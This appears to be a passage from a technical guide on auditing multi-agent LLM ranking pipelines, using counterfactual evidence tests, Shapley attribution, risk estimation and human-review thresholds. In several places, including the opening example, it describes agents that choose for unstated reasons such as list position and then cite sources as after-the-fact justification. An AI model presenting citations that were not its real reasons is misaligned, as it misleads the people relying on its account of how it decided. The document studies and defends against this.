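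The survey also found that few systems link claims to evidence in detail and use those links for more than one purpose, such as checking support, finding faults or recovering from errors. A team may therefore have to connect several tools to trace a score back to its source page and then correct the ranking. The researchers built their collection by following citations from 15 starting works, so they may have missed a suitable tool, and this field changes quickly.

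The reason for a choice is the hardest thing to trace. Suppose the ranking agent favours A because A comes first in its input, and then looks for a justification. It finds the five-year claim, cites it correctly and passes every step. Step 1 collects all the passages that could support a sentence, whether or not the agent relied on them. An auditor can use those passages to confirm that the evidence justifies the 8, but has to change the evidence and rerun the ranking to find out whether the agent would have given A an 8 without it.

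## Testing a ranking by changing its evidence

Rerunning a ranking with changed evidence can show whether A's 8 for reliability depends on the pages that the ranking agent cites for it.

### Why a correct citation may not be the reason for a score

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish whether a cited page supports a statement from whether the page helped to produce it. A model can answer from memory and then look for a page that agrees. They tested this on Command R+, a model built to answer with citations. They took short phrases that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to other documents and asked the same questions again. When the model repeated a phrase, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was random, and 57% of the time if it was relevant but previously uncited. The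 57% probably overstates the problem, because citing a relevant page that now contains the answer is fairly reasonable. Command R+ is also more than two years old.

Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, removed documents one at a time and measured how the model's output changed. In their worked example, a small model was asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood shared a nationality. Removing one of the sources it cited had little effect on its output, while removing each of seven uncited sources changed it. But their score counts any change in wording, and they set the threshold for "influential" near the median, so about half the documents will usually pass it. For a ranking, it is better to measure changes in the scores and the order.

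### Five tests

The table applies five tests to supplier A's first place.

| Test | What the auditor changes | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged rerun | Nothing | Share of runs in which A isn't first (the baseline) |
| Removal | Deletes the pages that carry the five-year claim | Rise in that share above the baseline |
| Reversal | Changes the claim to "major repairs within the first year" | Rise in that share, and the fall in A's reliability score |
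| Restored hedge | Puts "should" and "under suitable conditions" back into the summary | Share of runs in which A's reliability score falls by more than 0.2, above the baseline |
| Original passages | Replaces the summary with the passages behind it | Rise in the share of runs in which A isn't first |

After changing the evidence, the auditor has to rerun every later step. *Project Ariadne* (2026) does this for a single agent by replacing one step of its reasoning with a contradictory one and regenerating everything that follows. If the auditor deletes a page, the researcher agent has to rewrite the summary from the remaining pages. It also has to rewrite the summary from all the pages for the baseline runs, or the auditor will mistake the agent's normal variation for an effect of the deletion.

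The auditor should work out in advance how reversing the claim ought to change the ranking. If the reversed claim justifies a 3 for reliability, A's total is 4.7 and A should come last by a wide margin. If A still comes first, the agent isn't following the evidence. A stricter version swaps all the evidence about A and B but leaves the names in place. B should then beat A. If A stays ahead, the agent favours A's name or its place in the list, and repeating the test with the suppliers in a different order shows which.

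Restoring the hedge is a narrower test of whether the source's wording affects the ranking. If adding "should" back lowers A's reliability score to 7.7, A's total drops to 7.05 and B wins, so the missing word decided the ranking. If the score stays at 8 with the hedge but falls sharply when the claim is reversed, it depends on the claim but little on how firmly the source states it.

Replacing the summary with passages changes the length and format of the evidence as well as its content. If the ranking changes, the auditor can have the researcher agent summarize the same passages again. If the new summary produces the same ranking as the passages, the original summary probably contained a mistake. If it produces the original ranking, the cause may be a detail that the researcher agent regularly drops, or the way the ranking agent handles longer text.

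*Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (Usman, 2026) examines whether a short reversal test predicts how much a longer reading will sway a model's workplace decisions. Each model read five posts that favoured office work or five mirror-image posts that favoured remote work, then made six decisions. Usman compared the difference between the two conditions with the difference after 45 new posts. Across 18 combinations of model and decision, the two differences had a rank correlation of 0.855. The short test flagged 9 of the 13 combinations in which the longer reading had a substantial effect, and raised no false alarms. It missed the other four, so a ranking that passes a short reversal test may still be easy to sway with more evidence. The posts were synthetic and covered one subject, and three GPT-5.6 agents showed no statistically significant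 effect from the 45 posts.

### How often the ranking changes by chance

Agents can reach different conclusions from identical inputs. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), two runs on the same financial data disagreed 12% to 20% of the time, depending on the model. So if B comes first in a single run with altered inputs, that is weak evidence that the alteration changed the ranking.

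Suppose A fails to come first in 3 of 20 unchanged runs (15%) and in 15 of 20 runs without the five-year claim (75%). The effect of removal is the difference, 60 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.75 × 0.25/20 + 0.15 × 0.85/20) ≈ 0.125

or 12.5 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Smaller effects need many more runs. Detecting a rise from 15% to 25% takes about 250 runs of each version for an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a similar calculation for coding agents, in which detecting a two-point improvement on a 500-task test took about 9 runs and a one-point improvement about 36.

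Recording the average margin as well as the winner makes the test more sensitive. A claim might raise a supplier's lead from 0.2 to 0.6 points without ever changing who comes first, and a count of winners would not show this effect.

### Removing one copy or all of them

If the auditor deletes only the blog, the catalogue or the directory, the researcher agent still finds the five-year claim in the other two, so A keeps its 8 and the ranking stays the same. An auditor who tries only single deletions might conclude that none of the three pages matters.

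Deleting all three pages leaves no evidence for A's score of 8. If the ranking agent then gives A a 7, A drops from first place to last. The auditor therefore has to identify the pages that share an origin and remove them together.

*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often removing evidence from a single place gives a misleading result. Its questions covered long documents in which a chart, a paragraph and a summary may all give the same figure. Each model received six pages. The researchers masked either the location that the benchmark listed as the evidence or every location they had found, then counted how many previously correct answers stayed correct.

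| Model | Correct answers tested | Survived masking of the listed location | Survived masking of every known location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% |

For 41% to 56% of these answers, masking the listed location made no difference, but masking every copy made the answer wrong. Masking random lines of the same total area changed only 4% to 10% of answers. GPT-6.1 switched between right and wrong on 3% of the comparison questions when given the same input again, so chance explains little of the result. However, the samples are small, and the researchers chose questions whose answers appeared in more than one place. Some answers stayed correct after every copy was masked because the figure was still visible elsewhere, such as in a logo, so the true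 dependence may be higher.

Finding every copy is difficult because a keyword search also matches unrelated text. When software hid every block of text that contained the key words or numbers, only 27% of the extra blocks were real copies. Adding a model to check each candidate raised this to 61%. In the pump pages, a search for "five years" would also turn up five-year warranties and the ages of companies.

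If A loses first place only when all three pages are removed, the ranking depends on the claim they share, but the agent may have taken it from any of them.

### Sharing credit with Shapley values

An auditor may want a number for each page's contribution. Leave-one-out scoring, which measures the change when one page is missing, gives each of the three copies zero. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, avoids this. It adds the pages in a random order and gives each one the average change it makes when it arrives:

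φᵢ = E[U(P ∪ {i}) − U(P)]

where P is the set of pages that arrive before page i, and U is the result with a given set of pages, measured from the result with none.

Let U be the gain in A's margin over B. With none of the three pages, A is 0.4 points behind B. With at least one, A is 0.1 ahead, so U is 0.5. The first page added produces the whole gain, and the other two add nothing. Each page comes first in a third of the possible orders, so its average contribution is 0.5/3, or about 0.17.

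Leave-one-out scoring can also give too much credit. Suppose A's reliability score requires both a test report and a second page confirming that the test used salt water. Removing either page loses the full 0.5, so the two leave-one-out scores add up to 1.0, twice the real gain. Shapley values give each page 0.25.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same contrast for agents. When two agents duplicate each other, leave-one-out scoring fails because either can do the other's work, but their Shapley values should be equal.

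Shapley values can still give a claim more credit because it is repeated. Suppose an independent test also justifies the 8 by itself. The four pages are then interchangeable and get 0.125 each, so the three copies of the manufacturer's claim together get 0.375, three times as much as the test. Treating the copies as a single contributor gives the claim and the test 0.25 each. The auditor should therefore group pages by origin before calculating the values.

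The main drawback is cost. An exact calculation needs a result for every possible subset of pages, or 2ᵐ subsets for m pages:

| Pages | Leave-one-out, including the full set | Exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 |

Repeating every ranking 20 times to average out random variation would multiply these figures by 20. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) samples subsets instead and suggests about ten model calls per document, or 400 for 40 pages. Its approximation assumes that the documents are independent, which the paper describes as unrealistic for pages retrieved to answer one question.

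*MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) describes a method in which a model splits the answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point, then code calculates Shapley values from those scores. On one set of questions, this used 5.4% of the tokens of the full calculation and agreed well with human labels of which sources were relevant. But the method never reruns the system with sources missing, so it measures how well each page supports the ranking rather than whether the page influenced it.

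### Removing a page before or after the search

Deleting a stored page after the search tests whether the ranking depended on that page, while blocking it before the search tests what the pipeline would have done without it. The results can be quite different. With the catalogue, the directory and the blog blocked, the researcher agent might find the same claim on another distributor's site, and A would stay first. Or it might find a repair firm's log of breakdowns that it would not otherwise have opened.

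*Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that early findings can affect the rest of a search. Two models searched collections of medical studies for 200 questions, with either supporting or opposing studies listed first. The researchers scored each study from −1 to 1 according to which side it supported. The average score of the studies an agent read differed by 0.24 between the two orders, although the available studies were the same.

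They also developed a statistical correction that uses the part of the collection an agent read to estimate what the whole collection supports. They proved that such a correction can't measure the effect of changing the search, because it is designed to give the same answer whichever search the agent ran. An auditor who wants to know how the search affected a ranking has to run the search again.

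### Comparing matched runs

A removal test covers one ranking. To learn how a pipeline usually responds to errors, a team can run many tasks twice, once normally and once with a planted error, and compare what every agent received and wrote. In November 2026, Yu and colleagues built a benchmark for this, ErrPropBench-10, with 1,500 questions from ten settings, including black holes, blockchain and Roman history. In their experiments, an error in shared input did far more damage than an error in one agent's input.

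Their method, REPA, estimates how much of an error each agent passes on. For a two-agent pipeline, a simplified version is

change in ranking output = z × r × s

where z is the size of the change in the sources, r is the share that reaches the summary, and s is the share of the summary's change that reaches the ranking agent's output. If r is 0.8 and s is 0.5, 40% of the original change remains. The full method tracks four kinds of error, such as factual errors and unfaithful use of sources, and allows one kind to turn into another.

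REPA's predictions of which conditions would be most affected had a rank correlation of about 0.84 with the measured effects. A model that linked the planted error directly to the final output, leaving out the agents in between, averaged 0.47. Across the ten settings, REPA's correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

REPA could also help locate faults. When the researchers disabled one agent, REPA correctly identified it 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method that looked only for the largest change. But the disabled agent was always the first in the chain and produced an obvious placeholder, so ordinary mistakes would probably be harder to locate.

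The benchmark measures changes in text and in answer accuracy. Testing a ranking pipeline would require separate matched runs that measure scores and margins.

### Estimating risk from run logs

Rerunning every ranking many times is expensive, so a team needs a way to choose which ones to test. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, published in October 2026, estimate each agent's chance of error from a completed run log. Their method, IE-Prop, learns from past runs in which the right answers are known. For a ranking agent that receives one summary, the estimated risk is

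σ(b + (1 − r)d₀ + r × d₁)

where b reflects signs of uncertainty in the ranking agent's own output, r is the researcher agent's estimated risk, and σ converts the total into a probability. A small neural network reads the exchange between the agents and supplies d₀, the adjustment if the researcher was right, and d₁, the adjustment if it was wrong. A negative d₁ fits a ranking agent that seems to have corrected a mistake.

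If b is −1, d₀ is −0.5 and d₁ is 1.5, raising the researcher agent's risk from 30% to 60% raises the ranking agent's risk from 29% to 43%.

AUROC is the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher risk estimate than a right one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. IE-Prop's AUROC was about 0.05 higher on average than that of a method that read only the last agent's task and output. In sequential systems, which most resemble a two-agent ranking pipeline, the average gain was only 0.015 to 0.030, depending on model size. Passing risk estimates along the chain raised the average AUROC in those systems from 0.631 to 0.655.

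At that level, the method would put a wrong answer above a right one about two thirds of the time. That is accurate enough for deciding which rankings to examine first, but not for approving one. The experiments used four-agent systems built from Qwen3 models with at most 4 billion parameters. The learned adjustments are associations, so a high estimate doesn't prove that the researcher agent caused the error.

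### Which rankings a person should review

Ao and colleagues prove that a case should go to a human reviewer when the expected loss from the best automatic decision exceeds the expected loss from review. The loss from review includes the reviewer's time, any delay and the mistakes the reviewer will still make.

If a review costs $500 and removes three quarters of the expected loss, the expected cost with review is $500 plus a quarter of the original expected loss.

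| Decision | Chance of a wrong choice | Cost if wrong | Expected loss without review | Expected loss with review | Review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close ranking, small order | 40% | $1,000 | $400 | $600 | No |
| Close ranking, large order | 40% | $20,000 | $8,000 | $2,500 | Yes |
| Clear ranking, small order | 2% | $1,000 | $20 | $505 | No |
| Clear ranking, safety-critical pump | 2% | $1,000,000 | $20,000 | $5,500 | Yes |

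With these figures, review is worthwhile when the expected loss without it exceeds about $667. The 40% matches the earlier example in which A had a 60% chance of being the best supplier.

A small margin therefore isn't enough to justify a review. It makes a wrong choice more likely, but if two suppliers really are almost equally good, choosing the wrong one does little harm. A small margin matters more when one doubtful claim could be badly wrong, for instance if A's pumps might fail quickly in salt water. Ao and colleagues likewise argue against sending cases to a person merely because agents disagree or the chain is long.

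The rule works only if the estimated chance of error is accurate. If the researcher agent missed a recall of A's pumps, that estimate can be too low, and the ranking can go unreviewed. A team should therefore also check a random sample of rankings, including ones the rule would not select for review.

### What a random sample can show

If every ranking has a chance p of being wrong, the chance of finding no failures in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence makes this equal to 0.05. For 60 cases,

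p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

so 60 cases without a failure still allow a failure rate of about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer. Ruling out a rate above 2% takes 149 cases without a failure, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299. With one failure in 60, the limit rises to about 8%.

A sample of 60 can also show no failures by luck. If a pipeline ranks the wrong option first 2% of the time, about 30% of such audits would find no failures.

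The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every failure. If they catch only 80%, the limit after 60 clean cases rises from 4.9% to about 6.1%. The sample also has to come from the rankings that the team wants to judge. The team can learn little about how the pipeline ranks job applicants from 60 good rankings of pump suppliers, and it can't estimate the failure rate for all cases from a sample of flagged ones.

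### An audit in order

For a single ranking, an auditor can work in this order:

1. Save the run log, and use the same model versions in every test.
2. Recalculate the totals in code and find the smallest change in a score that would alter first place.
3. Trace that score back to its pages, for example with the method of Hirsch and colleagues, and read the passages. Correct any plain mistake before going further.
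4. Group the pages by origin.
5. Estimate the expected loss from a wrong choice. If it is too small to justify more tests, stop.
6. Rerun the unchanged ranking 20 times, then run the removal, reversal, restored-hedge and original-passage tests 20 times each. That makes 100 ranking runs, plus any new summaries.
7. If first place depends on one origin, look for independent evidence. If a reversal barely changes the scores, fix the ranking agent. If the original passages change the winner, have the researcher agent rewrite the summary and check it against them.
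8. Rerun the corrected ranking and update the expected loss. Send the case to a person if that loss still exceeds the loss from review, with the deciding passage at the top of the file.

For the pipeline as a whole, the team should also regularly draw a random sample of completed rankings and have someone check each one against the sources and search again for anything the researcher agent missed. It should draw a new sample whenever it changes a model or a prompt, because the earlier results apply to the old version.
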